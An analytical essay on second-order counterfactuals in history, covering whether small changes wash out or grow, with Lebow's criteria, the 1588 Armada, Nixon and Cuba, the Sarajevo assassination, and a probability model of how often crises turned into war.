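# Second-order counterfactuals: whether small changes to history wash out or grow

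## What a second-order counterfactual is

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A second-order counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened next, after the imagined change took effect, and especially whether later events would have brought history back to its actual course. Historians and political scientists care about this because many claims about causes depend on it. For example, saying that a murder caused a war implies that there would have been no war without the murder. If some other provocation would have set off much the same war a year later, the murder explains little more than when the war began.

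A woman runs for the 8:10 train, gets on just before the doors close, reaches her job interview at nine and gets the job. Had she been five seconds slower, she would have missed the train and therefore the interview. The missed train is the antecedent, the change that a counterfactual makes to real events. The missed interview is the consequent, the result that the change supposedly produces. Because a five-second delay is enough to make her miss the train, the antecedent is also a minimal rewrite, meaning one small change that could easily have happened. But she might then have phoned the firm from the platform, been seen at two o'clock instead, and had the job by evening after all. The afternoon appointment is a second-order counterfactual. Anyone who raises it can accept that the delay would have made her miss the nine o'clock interview, and still hold that by evening this would have made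 no difference.

The preference for small antecedents goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) gives Weber's reason, which is that the more an imagined change disturbs people's values, goals and surroundings, the harder it becomes to tell how they would have acted. To find out what Ronald Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War, Lebow would rather imagine John Hinckley's bullet striking a few millimetres away than invent a chain of events in which Reagan loses the 1980 election. A small change must also have some basis in the circumstances of the time. An uglier Cleopatra might have changed Roman history, but nothing in those circumstances would have given her a different nose, so the antecedent is arbitrary.

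Jack Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that the rule applies to the antecedent and leaves open the size of the consequent, which the inquiry has to establish. Even if an event could easily have gone the other way, the outcome it led to might have come about regardless.

### Lebow's eighth criterion

Lebow's article in the journal *World Politics* reviews two books by the historian Niall Ferguson and closes with eight criteria for plausible-world counterfactuals, those whose antecedents a reader can accept as possible for the time and place. The eighth requires the analyst to look past the consequent. Even where there is good reason to think that the antecedent would produce the consequent, Lebow writes, later developments may return history to the course from which the antecedent diverted it. Nobody can trace everything that might follow,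 because each development would have consequences of its own, so the analyst need only name the course of events most likely to undo the consequent and say something about how likely it is. The analyst must also consider developments that leave the consequent in place but remove the reason for caring about it. People pick a consequent for the sake of some larger effect (the interview matters because of the job), and the consequent loses its interest if that effect doesn't follow.

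Lebow gives four sources from which such developments can come. The train can illustrate all of them.

- Some come from the enabling counterfactuals, the additional changes that bring the antecedent about. If heavy snow makes the woman miss her train, the same snow may hold up the interviewer.
- Some follow from the antecedent. Having missed the train, she may take a taxi.
- Some arise from the consequent. Having missed the interview, she may ask for another.
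- Some come from an interaction among these. The taxi may be too slow to save her and the interviewer's delay too short, yet the two together get her into the room on time.

Lebow suggests that when second-order counterfactuals interact, we might speak of "third-order" counterfactuals, and he warns that these too can have profound consequences.

Ferguson claimed in *The Pity of War* that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. This is one of the arguments under review, and it shows how the criterion is useful. His antecedent was General Erich Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army, and he reasoned that a stronger Germany would have shown more restraint. Lebow has several objections, including that a larger army could just as well have made German leaders more confident of victory. The objection that bears on second-order counterfactuals is that France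 and Russia would have noticed the increase. If each had added only half as many men, together they would have matched it, and the German general staff would have gained no advantage.

Such an arms race is a restoring mechanism, a process or set of actors that pulls events back towards their original course. Lebow infers from the tit-for-tat pattern of prewar arms races that France and Russia would have responded on that scale, but he does not establish it. His point still damages Ferguson's argument, because Ferguson had not considered any response.

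### The Armada lands, and Nixon wins

The article's fullest example of a return comes from the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker. In 1588 Philip II of Spain sent a fleet, the Armada, to invade England, and the invasion failed. Martin and Parker think it came close to succeeding. With better communication, different decisions by local commanders or better weather, the Spanish might have landed an army, which would almost certainly have conquered the country. A Spanish conquest of England is about as large a consequent as a counterfactual can have.

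Martin and Parker then consider what would have happened later. Philip II's successor, Philip III, was a far less capable ruler and would have had enormous difficulty holding together an empire that had already grown too large. They believe England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. As Lebow relates it, this return to something like the actual course of history rests on conditions that the landing would not have removed. Philip III would still have inherited an overextended empire, and a rebellious England would hardly have eased the strain. The argument has some substance because it doesn't need a second stroke of luck to cancel the first, but it remains a judgement about how one king would have handled a revolt that never took place.

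In the other example, Richard Nixon wins the American presidential election of 1960, which in reality he narrowly lost to John F. Kennedy. When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba two years later, Kennedy actually ordered a naval blockade. According to the argument, Nixon would have bombed the missile sites, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy and would not have had Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, to argue for restraint. In one version, the bombing leads to an invasion of Cuba and then to nuclear war.

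Lebow finds the premises reasonable and uses them against the conclusion. In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles, with American backing, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and the invasion faltered. A president hawkish enough to bomb Cuba in 1962 might well have sent American troops to rescue it in 1961. If Castro had fallen then, there would have been no communist Cuba to which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could send missiles a year later. President Nixon never orders his air strike because he never faces the crisis. (On his first telling Lebow writes that Nixon "might well" have committed the troops; when he returns to the example some pages later it has become "probably", with no further evidence in between.)

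The chain of reasoning from Nixon's temperament to the air strike is intact, but the antecedent also has an earlier effect, outside that chain, that removes the occasion for the strike. It would have had many other effects too. A different president appoints a different secretary of defense, who brings in a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and the change passes down through promotions to officers whose individual conduct mattered during the Berlin and Cuban crises. Lebow therefore files the example under his seventh criterion, which concerns the interconnectedness of causes, rather than his eighth.

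The Nixon case also ends differently from Martin and Parker's Armada case, in which England regains its independence. The supposed consequent, an air strike and perhaps a nuclear war, no longer follows, but the altered world still differs from the real one because Castro does not return to power in Cuba.

### A term with several owners

Lebow credits the idea both to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and to himself. He cites Tetlock's unpublished 1999 manuscript, "Distinguishing Frivolous from Serious Counterfactuals", for the statement that later developments can return history to its course. But when he sorts his eight criteria by origin, he traces four to a list that Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published in 1996, credits one to Tetlock, and claims three for himself, including the eighth. Tetlock probably made the observation and Lebow turned it into a requirement, which would make both attributions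 right.

The phrase "second-order counterfactual" first appears in the article where Lebow reports a survey of international relations specialists that he and Tetlock carried out. The specialists most inclined to accept general theories of world politics were the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals and the most likely to use second-order counterfactuals to return a diverted history to its course. Lebow cites Tetlock's 1998 paper, "Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense", for the phrase. The close-call counterfactual in that title is a different idea, a claim that some other outcome nearly happened.

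Lebow uses "second-order" inconsistently. Ferguson had suggested that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, a victorious Germany might have turned the continent into something like the European Union. Lebow objects that this assumes a long string of second-order counterfactuals, each taking history further from its actual course: Russia also loses, the conquered peoples become reconciled to German dominance, and Germany wants no more wars. In a later article, *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, Lebow (2009) uses the phrase for a change that returns history to its actual course. In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, the aviator Charles Lindbergh defeats Franklin Roosevelt in the 1940 election, but a contrived plot turn near the end undoes the divergence. Lebow calls that turn Roth's second-order counterfactual. Critics found it unconvincing, but Lebow thinks its credibility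 doesn't matter, since the invented world had by then served its purpose. Unlike a novelist, someone arguing about causes needs second-order counterfactuals that are credible.

Two narrower terms cover only second-order counterfactuals that return history to its original course. Tetlock and Parker (2006) called them "reversionary". Levy accepts that word or his own, "redirecting", which he had already used in a handbook chapter. He wants a separate term to distinguish developments that bring history back from other second-order counterfactuals. By his definition, the English revolt against Philip III is a redirecting counterfactual, while the fall of Castro in 1961 is only a second-order one. Levy adds that history may return because of an outside event unconnected with the original change, or because people see where events are heading and act to prevent it.

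### Absorbed, persists, compounds

The divergence is the difference between the altered course of events and the real one. It is absorbed if it shrinks away, persists if it stays about the same size, and compounds if it grows. If a woman gets a job at two o'clock instead of nine, the divergence is absorbed by the evening. If the firm turns her away and she finds a similar job across the street, it persists. If she can only find a job abroad, and she settles there and raises a family, it compounds.

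The initial size of a change is a poor guide to whether its effects will fade or grow. A Spanish conquest of England would have been a huge change, but its effects might have faded within decades. Lebow contrasts this with a small event that may have shaped a continent. In 1572 the duke of Alba, who commanded the Spanish army against the Dutch rebels, fell ill during the siege of Haarlem. His inexperienced son took over and refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the revolt. Philip II and his nephew, the duke of Parma, came to believe that only English support kept the Dutch fighting, so they decided to deal with England directly. This led to the Armada, whose defeat, Parker suggests, opened North America to colonists from northern Europe and made the United States possible.

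The story is a good one, and it traces how an illness contributed to what happened, but Lebow doesn't apply his own test to it. He doesn't ask the second-order question of whether a healthy duke would have spared Spain the quarrel with England or only postponed it. He does concede that many small changes, perhaps most, have consequences that die down over time, while a few have consequences that grow, as in the butterfly effect. He thinks the real problem is determining which are which.

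Whether a change washes out or grows depends partly on how one describes the outcome. In the Armada example, if the outcome is whether England governs itself fifty years later, history has absorbed the Spanish landing, because on Martin and Parker's account England does govern itself by then, as it did in reality. The settlement of North America might have gone differently. Jamestown, the first lasting English settlement there, dates from 1607. An England that had spent even part of the intervening years under Spanish occupation might have founded no such colony, or founded it later and somewhere else. If Parker is right about what the Armada's defeat made possible, that divergence could have kept growing long after the occupation ended. Lebow allows for this, remarking that even a brief occupation could have had lasting effects on European politics or in realms that Martin and Parker did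 not consider.

So the effects of the same landing can wash out or grow depending on the level of description, meaning how finely one specifies the outcome. Two people can disagree about whether history "would have gone back" and both be right, if one has national independence in mind and the other has colonies. Levy asks for the same precision about 1914, where it matters whether the war avoided is a local war or a world war, and whether it is avoided for a summer or for several years. But he recommends only moderate specificity, because every added detail makes an antecedent or an outcome less probable.

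### The arithmetic of long chains

That warning rests on a piece of arithmetic that people often misread. If a consequent depends on several steps, and all of them must happen, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have occurred. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant case. Suppose that Mozart, who died at thirty-five, had lived to sixty-five, and that as a result there had been no world wars and no Holocaust. At least five things have to go right. Mozart must survive, and he must develop a new style. Others must take it up. Romanticism must lose ground to it, and the change in the arts must have large political effects, here a weaker nationalism. The last step hides several more, such as reforms that hold Austria-Hungary together and a Germany content with its place. Give every step an even chance,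 and the results are

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 for five steps, and

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004 for eight.

(Lebow prints .003 for the second figure, but the exact value is 0.00390625.) Psychologists call finding a story more believable because it has more detail the conjunction fallacy, and avoiding it is the sixth of the eight criteria.

The Mozart story depends on eight steps that can each go either way, which makes 2⁸, or 256, possible sequences. At even odds, each sequence has a probability of about 0.004, and the Mozart world needs one particular sequence. The other 255 share the remaining 0.996. Most of them lead to other worlds, with different composers and different wars, and the calculation gives no reason to think that any of them leads to the twentieth century that actually happened. The 0.996 is therefore not the probability of the world as we know it. Lebow likewise says that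 the low figure shows only that a given antecedent is very unlikely to lead to one specific result far off in time, not that the present state of affairs was bound to come about.

He also made the point in reverse, in a short story whose characters live in a world where Mozart reached sixty-five and the great catastrophes never happened. They try to imagine a world where he died at thirty-five, and come up with a milder version of the real twentieth century. A critic in the story then shows that such a world is politically and statistically improbable. Lebow meant this to expose the "conservative bias" of statistical reasoning about alternative worlds, which makes every world except one's own look far-fetched.

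Someone who predicts a return to the original course must multiply the probabilities of its steps, as with any other sequence of events. For England to resume its old path after a Spanish conquest, Spain's grip has to weaken, the English have to revolt, and the revolt has to succeed. If the prediction is that England would have gone back to the same reigns, marriages and wars it actually had, then perhaps only one sequence in 256 fits, and the return is as improbable as the Mozart world. If the prediction is only that England would have been independent again by 1650, a great many sequences may fit. If 200 of the 256 do, the probability is 200/256, or about 0.78. (These counts are invented for illustration.) The broader description accounts for part of the higher probability. The rest has to come from a restoring mechanism, some reason why different sequences should keep leading to the same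 outcome, such as an empire too large to hold. With such a mechanism the steps are no longer coin tosses, since each failed revolt may leave the conditions for another. Because the probability depends on how the outcome is described, Lebow wants researchers to state whether they are predicting a specific world, a set of worlds that share some characteristic, or any world other than the real one.

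The event needed to restore the original course may itself be rare. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2015), argues that if Lenin had died early in 1917, his followers would not have overthrown Alexander Kerensky's government by force. Another radical party could in principle have tried instead, but in decades of reading about the period Caplan has not come across one that seriously considered it. He allows that some other horror might have ruined Russia given a few more decades, but the civil war that followed the First World War would probably not have happened.

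## Would a European war have come without the Sarajevo assassination?

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife, Sophie, in the Bosnian capital, Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, obtained a promise of German support and declared war on Serbia a month after the killings. Russia mobilised its army in Serbia's defence, Germany attacked Russia's ally France through Belgium, and Britain had joined the war by the night of 4 August.

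The archduke's survival is about as plausible a small change as history offers. One of Princip's accomplices had already attacked the procession that morning and missed. Princip got his chance only because the leading cars later took a wrong turning, and the archduke's car stopped in front of him while they backed up. Levy thinks the plot was, beforehand, more likely to fail than to succeed. The dispute is about what would have followed if it had failed. The British historian F. H. Hinsley held that if the Sarajevo crisis had not brought on a great war, some other crisis would soon have done so. If he was right, a missed shot would have changed the date of the war and the excuse for it, and its effects would have washed out within a few years.

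Levy points out that Austria-Hungary's response, and so the likelihood of war, would depend on how the archduke survived. Princip might shoot and miss, or kill only the archduke's wife, Sophie. He might never fire after his accomplice's failure, or there might be no plot at all. A failed plot would still have given Austria-Hungary a grievance against Serbia, and a widowed archduke might have wanted revenge. Lebow's version is the simplest, with the procession keeping to its planned route and the couple going home alive.

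### Powder kegs and streetcars

In Hinsley's claim, the assassination is a trigger, an event that sets off a war when other conditions are already in place. Those conditions, such as alliances, arms races and war plans, change slowly and make war possible whenever a trigger occurs. Levy calls this a "powder keg" model, in which the powder and the spark are each necessary and together sufficient. Without the assassination, the conditions would still have been there, and war would have depended on whether another trigger occurred.

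McGeorge Bundy gave the best-known answer, though he was talking about Vietnam. In February 1965 Vietcong guerrillas attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States responded by bombing North Vietnam. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, open their account of the escalation with a chapter whose title includes the words "Pleiku Pulls the Trigger". Bundy disagreed. "Pleikus are like streetcars," he said; "if you miss one, another will come along shortly." (Levy, who quotes the remark, calls Bundy President Kennedy's national security adviser. He had been, but by 1965 he was serving Lyndon Johnson.)

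Events that winter support his view. The Vietcong attacked an air base at Bien Hoa on 1 November 1964 and an American officers' billet in Saigon on Christmas Eve, but Johnson did not retaliate for either. Three days after Pleiku, the Vietcong blew up another billet, at Qui Nhon. By then Bundy, who was in South Vietnam during the Pleiku attack, was recommending sustained bombing. Without Pleiku, an administration already close to a decision would still have had an occasion to start bombing within the week.

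Someone who wants a war can also create a trigger for it. Levy says that in the Vietnamese case, the trigger might have been a further attack that nobody in Washington foresaw, or an American provocation designed to let the United States escalate and blame its enemy.

The political scientist William Thompson applied the streetcar image to 1914 in "A Streetcar Named Sarajevo" (2003). He also wrote a chapter for a volume, edited by Goertz and Levy, on the causes of the First World War and the end of the Cold War. Their *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005) summarises his position that Europe had so many rivalries between states, interacting in such complicated ways, that events like the assassination were to be expected. Goertz and Levy compare his approach to the theory of "system accidents", failures in complex systems caused by combinations of faults nobody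 predicted. No one could have said which incident would set off the war. Thompson does not explicitly argue that the rivalries produced this particular murder, and he doesn't need to if another incident would have started the war instead.

By February 1965, attacks on Americans in Vietnam were coming every few weeks, and almost any of them would have been enough to trigger escalation. Whether another trigger would have replaced the Sarajevo assassination depends on how often possible triggers arose in Europe and how specific a trigger had to be to start a war.

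### Three causal chains

Lebow thinks the war required very particular circumstances. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, he accepts that Europe was dangerous in 1914 and compares the war to a house fire. Someone leaves a lighted candle on a windowsill. The window doesn't close properly, and a draught blows the curtain into the flame. The owners are out, and the smoke alarm that should alert the fire department has a dead battery. If any one of these things had been different, the house would not have burned down.

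Lebow calls this a confluence, an outcome that needs several independent causes to come together. He contrasts it with an outcome that can be reached by many separate routes, so that blocking one makes little difference. His example is death, which a careful diet cannot ultimately prevent. A missed shot in Sarajevo could have prevented the war if the war was a confluence, but would have closed only one route if there were many.

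His confluence consists of three causal chains. The German one begins with the fear of fighting France and Russia at the same time. In response, the army adopted the Schlieffen Plan, under which most German forces would invade France and occupy Paris before the Russians had advanced far into eastern Prussia. Improvements to Russia's railways and mobilisation threatened to make this impossible. France had helped pay for the railways, expecting that a Germany more afraid of a two-front war would be more cautious. German leaders instead concluded that if war had to come, it should come while they could still win.

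Leaders in Vienna were worried about the Balkans. Italy seized Tripoli from the Ottoman Empire in September 1911, and the war that followed gave Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece a chance to attack the Ottomans and drive them almost entirely out of Europe. According to Lebow, Serbia doubled its territory and population. With Russian backing, it then tried to organise an alliance against Austria-Hungary and stir up unrest among that empire's nationalities. Influential people in Vienna came to see war with Serbia as a solution.

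Russian leaders feared another humiliation. Japan had defeated them in 1904–5, a revolution had broken out at home in 1905, and in 1909 they had given way over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. They doubted that they could give way again without weakening their position abroad and at home.

Lebow argues that each chain resulted from bad decisions that governments could have avoided. Italy's invasion of Tripoli, for example, faced considerable opposition at home, and without the invasion the Balkan wars would not have started when they did. He also sees no particular reason why Germany's difficulties and Austria-Hungary's should have become acute in the same year. In 1912 and 1913, when Austria-Hungary came close to war with Serbia and then with Montenegro, German leaders felt less threatened and supported a diplomatic settlement. If the Balkan wars had come a few years earlier, Vienna's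 quarrel with Serbia might have peaked when Berlin was unwilling to fight over it.

The causal chains came together because leaders in all three capitals changed their minds and the other governments did not notice. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, had consistently refused to risk war, but in 1914 he took the risk, hoping for a diplomatic triumph that might break up the alliance between France and Russia. In Vienna, the chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, had wanted to attack Serbia for some time, and now the emperor and the foreign minister saw no alternative. The Serbs and Russians did not know this and kept acting in ways that increased the alarm. The Germans thought they could make Russia back down as it had in 1909, but that experience had made the Russians determined not to back down again.

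Lebow argues that the assassination met a set of political and psychological conditions that Austrian and German leaders needed before they would risk war. He thinks it possible but extremely unlikely that another provocation would have done the same. The murder of a Habsburg was not enough by itself. An Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth, the wife of Emperor Franz Joseph, to death in 1898, and no war followed. In 1914, however, Serbian officers had helped the killers get their weapons, and much of the government in Vienna was looking for a reason to attack Serbia.

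One detail in Lebow's account is a problem for the powder-keg model. He thinks it was "probably" the assassination that brought Bethmann-Hollweg to the point of accepting war. If so, a failed assassination would also have left Germany without the willingness to fight that any later trigger would have needed. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, since nobody can observe what the chancellor would have thought in July with the archduke alive. But anyone who says that another crisis would have started the war has to assume that Berlin would have been ready to accept it.

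### Would Germany have waited?

Lebow's remaining step is that the danger was temporary. He describes a two-year window in which the leaders of at least two great powers thought war served their interests better than peace. Goertz and Levy put the limit at three years, after which Germany could no longer have fought on two fronts. As Levy states the argument, growing Russian power would have forced the German army to abandon the Schlieffen Plan by 1917 and adopt a more defensive strategy. A country that plans to defend itself gains less by striking first, so German leaders would have had less reason to hurry in a crisis and would have taken fewer risks. The archduke's survival therefore only had to postpone war for two or three years, after which the danger would have declined on its own.

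Levy replies that this picture of 1917 is plausible, but that German leaders would have seen it coming and been highly motivated to prevent it. Many scholars, including Lebow, think that preventive reasoning (better to fight now than later on worse terms) was critical to Germany's decision in 1914. That reasoning would have become more compelling with each year of Russian growth. Levy concludes that Germany would in all likelihood have brought about a world war anyway. If no suitable crisis had arisen, its leaders would have created a pretext while they still had the chance.

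This is a redirecting counterfactual with a definite restoring mechanism, and it is a much stronger argument than a general feeling that Europe was heading for trouble. Lebow's own material partly supports it. He reports that historians of Germany nearly agree that Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg did not set out to provoke a European war, but believed that one was inevitable and that Germany's chances were getting worse every year. Someone who believed that would have worried about 1917 even without the assassination.

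On the other hand, Lebow notes that German chancellors rejected the army's demands for preventive war in 1905 and again in 1912. The 1905 refusal is especially hard for Levy's argument to explain. Russia had just lost a war and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany was unlikely ever to have better prospects. If the expectation of worse odds later were enough to make the German government fight, it would have fought then. The preventive argument explains why the generals wanted war better than it explains when a chancellor would agree to it.

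In his own chapter for Goertz and Levy, Levy argues that Germany's support for Austria-Hungary in 1914 also required the belief that Britain would stay out. A German government planning a war for 1916 would have needed to still believe this, or to have stopped caring whether Britain fought. In a footnote to the 2015 article, Levy says he would begin by asking whether the factors that combined with preventive logic in 1914 would have lasted, or come back, over the next two or three years. He does not answer the question there, so "in all likelihood" seems rather too confident.

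### Schroeder's unavoidable war

Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, argued that the war was unavoidable, and his argument did not rely on German calculations. He asked what could have caused the peace to continue, whereas most writers ask what caused the war and whether that cause might have been absent. He wanted historians to consider the options that statesmen of the time never noticed or took seriously, as well as those they debated. As Levy reports it, Schroeder thought the changes needed to avoid the war were too many and too difficult. The rules and norms that all the great powers followed in foreign policy made it almost impossible for their leaders to do everything that peace required.

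Schroeder distrusted arguments from a single altered event because he thought a major change alters too much to explain what really happened and a minor one alters too little. Levy considers this a real difficulty but thinks Schroeder underestimates how much can follow from a contingent event, and he gives the assassination as an example.

The method is a good way to test whether an outcome is robust, because it involves varying many conditions to see whether the result survives, whereas Lebow varies one. But it is poor at showing when a war would have come. Even if Europe's leaders could not do what a lasting peace required, the continent might still have gone a few more years without a general war. That delay would have been enough if Lebow is right that the danger was about to decline, but not if Schroeder is right that it was permanent.

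### The crises that passed

Europe's great powers were at peace with one another from 1871 to 1914. In *First World War*, Mulligan asks why a general war did not come much sooner if the international system was so militarised. "Why 1914 but Not Before?", a 2021 article he wrote with Levy, addresses this question by comparing the July crisis with four earlier crises.

- In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco. The dispute went to an international conference, where Germany found itself nearly isolated and accepted a settlement that favoured France.
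- In 1908–9 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia. Russia objected, but it had not recovered from its defeat by Japan, and it gave way when Germany demanded that it accept the annexation.
- In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir. Britain sided with France, and Germany settled for territory in central Africa.
- In 1912–13 the Balkan wars brought Austria-Hungary to the edge of war with Serbia. Germany advised restraint at the critical moments, and the powers' ambassadors, meeting in London, agreed on an independent Albania that kept Serbia away from the sea.

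In each earlier crisis, a government that could have started a war chose to compromise or retreat. The alliances and the arms race already existed then, so they cannot by themselves explain why the next crisis ended differently. Levy and Mulligan attribute the difference partly to the identity of the victim. Franz Ferdinand had been the strongest advocate of peace in Vienna. He feared that attacking Serbia would mean war with Russia, and in 1913 he had resisted Conrad's demands for an attack. His assassination gave the war party a pretext and removed its most powerful opponent. A border clash or a bomb on a train could also have supplied a pretext, but Franz Ferdinand would still have been there to oppose a war.

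Levy thus argued in 2015 that a world war would probably have come without the assassination, and in 2021 that the assassination does much to explain why one came. These positions are compatible because the assassination may have been necessary for a war in 1914 but not for one by 1917. The 2021 article is about why the crisis of July 1914 escalated, while the 2015 argument is about what German leaders would have done afterwards, as Russia continued to grow.

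Still, the 2021 finding makes the 2015 prediction harder to defend. Franz Joseph died in November 1916. If he had died at about the same time and his nephew Franz Ferdinand had still been alive, the strongest advocate of peace in Vienna would have become emperor just when, on Levy's argument, Germany was most anxious to fight. Germany's plans relied on the Austro-Hungarian army to hold off the Russians while its own army dealt with France. Germany could have attacked without its ally, but it would have been in a much weaker position.

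### How often a trigger comes

Bryan Caplan, who made the argument about Lenin's early death, doubts that another trigger would have arrived in time, because triggers the size of Sarajevo are rare. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on that rarity. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real chances.

Suppose that crises arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, that each has a probability p of escalating into a general war, and that the period of danger lasts T years. The expected number of crises that escalate is λpT. If the crises are independent of one another, the probability that none escalates is exp(−λpT), and so

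P(war) = 1 − exp(−λpT).

There were four crises in the nine years from 1905 to 1913, so λ is 4/9, or about 0.44 a year. T is 3 years on the longer version of Lebow's window. None of the four crises escalated, but that does not establish that p was zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so p = (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 1/6. Then λpT is about 0.22 and the probability of war is 20 percent. If the changes of mind in 1913 and 1914 had made escalation as likely as not, p would be 1/2 and the probability of war 49 percent.

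| Chance that a crisis escalates (p) | T = 2 years | T = 3 years | T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 14% | 20% | 52% |
| 1/2 | 36% | 49% | 89% |
| 1 | 59% | 74% | 99% |

The bottom row shows that even if every crisis were certain to end in war, there would be a 26 percent chance of getting through three years without a crisis. So if crises had kept arriving at the same rate, nobody could have been nearly sure of a war before 1917. Anyone as confident as Hinsley has to think either that the danger would have lasted much longer than Lebow allows or that crises would have become more frequent.

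Such triggers were far more frequent in Vietnam. There were four attacks on American bases and billets in about a hundred days, a rate of roughly fourteen a year. Even if each attack had only a 1/6 chance of leading to escalation, the chance of escalation within a year would be 90 percent. Bundy's remark describes Vietnam reasonably well, but it doesn't apply to Europe, which had a crisis every two years or so.

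Levy argues, in effect, that both p and λ would have changed over time. If p rises as 1917 approaches, from 1/6 in the first year to 1/3 in the second and 2/3 in the third, the exponent is λ times the sum of the yearly values of p, 4/9 × 7/6, or about 0.52. The probability of war is then 40 percent, with most of the risk in the last year. If Germany also starts manufacturing crises in that year, so that λ doubles, the probability rises to 56 percent. Lebow thinks a suitable provocation was extremely unlikely, so his estimate would be lower. With p at 1/20 and the original λ, the probability over three years is about 6 percent.

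These results do not depend much on how one counts the crises. If the Balkan troubles of 1912 and 1913 count as two crises, λ rises to 5/9, but Laplace's rule lowers p to 1/7, and the three-year figure moves only from 20 to 21 percent. The assumption that crises are independent is more doubtful. Russia's retreat in 1909 ended one crisis peacefully but made its leaders less willing to retreat in the next. If a settlement raises p in later crises, a run of peaceful outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. But governments may also get better at settling crises with practice. German and British diplomats had worked together in 1912–13 with some success.

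### Would a later war be the same war?

If Levy is right and Germany goes to war in 1917, whether history has returned to its original course depends on how specifically we describe the outcome. If we describe it as "a war among the European great powers in the 1910s", the outcome is the same with or without the assassination.

The effect of removing the assassination might well persist in the details of a later war. Lebow argues that by 1917 the Schlieffen Plan would have been obsolete or nearly so. If Germany had attacked Russia first, it would have had no need to march through Belgium, and without that invasion the British government would have found it harder to bring Britain into the war. Austria-Hungary would have had a different ruler. The war might have been shorter, or Germany might have won it.

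Most people who ask about Sarajevo care about what followed the war. Goertz and Levy mention scholars who think that without the war, the world might have avoided the Bolshevik revolution, Hitler's rise and the Second World War. A war that begins three years later, perhaps with different participants, need not lead to any of these. Lebow's rule requires an analyst to consider, among other possibilities, that the consequent, a great war, could still occur without the later events that make people care about it.

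Lebow took this counterfactual much further in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014), which describes a better and a worse version of a world without the First World War. In the better one, he develops hopes from his earlier chapter, where Germany gradually becomes a constitutional monarchy, Russia does not become communist and there is no Holocaust. In the worse one, Germany remains authoritarian and there is a nuclear war in 1975.

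The nuclear war could count as a return only if the outcome is defined as something like "the great powers fight a catastrophic war in the twentieth century". It comes sixty-one years after Sarajevo, with weapons that did not exist in 1914, and nothing in the story pulls events back towards a war like the one that began that year. A definition that broad also makes the "war anyway" position almost impossible to disprove. In the formula, P(war) approaches 1 as T increases, so long as λ and p stay above zero. A prediction of any kind of war, with no time limit, will therefore come true eventually, but it explains very little about 1914.

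Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany who wrote *Altered Pasts* (2013), objects more generally that histories of this kind begin with chance and then become determinist. In them, a driver's wrong turning is enough to change the history of the world, but each event then leads smoothly to the next for decades, with no further accidents. Levy makes the same complaint and calls it ironic that scholars who use counterfactuals to show that the world is contingent then argue in this way.

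Evans's objection has some force against Lebow. He believes that the war of 1914 required separate causes to coincide by accident, and such accidents would have kept happening in a world at peace. Lebow partly answers the objection by telling two stories instead of one, which admits that events could have gone in more than one direction, but each story still has to hold for decades. The objection also applies to Levy's own prediction. Between 1914 and 1917 a chancellor might have fallen, the kaiser might have died, or Russia might have had another revolution and stopped looking so dangerous. The objection applies least to the modest claim that there would have been no general war in August 1914, because that claim assumes only that the summer would have passed without another major crisis.

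## A different leader: President Gore, the Iraq War and assassins who missed

Levy and Mulligan's point about Franz Ferdinand assumes that nobody else in Vienna could have held back the war party as he had. An older argument holds that when a leader is missing, somebody else comes forward and does much the same job. Friedrich Engels, in *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894, took Napoleon as his example. It was an accident that this particular Corsican became military dictator of France, Engels wrote, but war had exhausted the French Republic and made a dictator necessary. Without Napoleon, another man would have filled the place. For proof Engels claimed that the man "has always been found as soon as he became necessary", and he named Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. (He thought the same of discoveries, including Marx's theory of history.)

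This is weak evidence, because Engels lists only cases in which someone turned up. If a country needed a Cromwell and never got one, he would have no famous name to cite. He also allows that the substitute may be good or bad and may take a long time to appear, so very little could prove him wrong.

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), worked the example out properly. Suppose a bullet had killed Bonaparte at the battle of Arcole in 1796. Other generals would have won less brilliantly in Italy, but France had the best soldiers in Europe and would still have come through its wars. By 1799 the French middle class wanted order above all, and the politician Emmanuel Sieyès was looking for a "good sword", a general who could impose it. He and his allies considered several others before Bonaparte. (Plekhanov has one of them, Jourdan, dying at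 the battle of Novi, but the general who died there was Joubert.)

Plekhanov has a better reason than Engels for expecting a substitute for Napoleon. The Revolution had opened the army to talent, and in 1789 the future commanders Augereau, Lannes and Brune were a fencing master, a dyer and a compositor. Plekhanov also explains why Napoleon looks irreplaceable, which he calls an optical illusion. Once Napoleon held the post, nobody else could have it, so we never saw what the others would have done with it.

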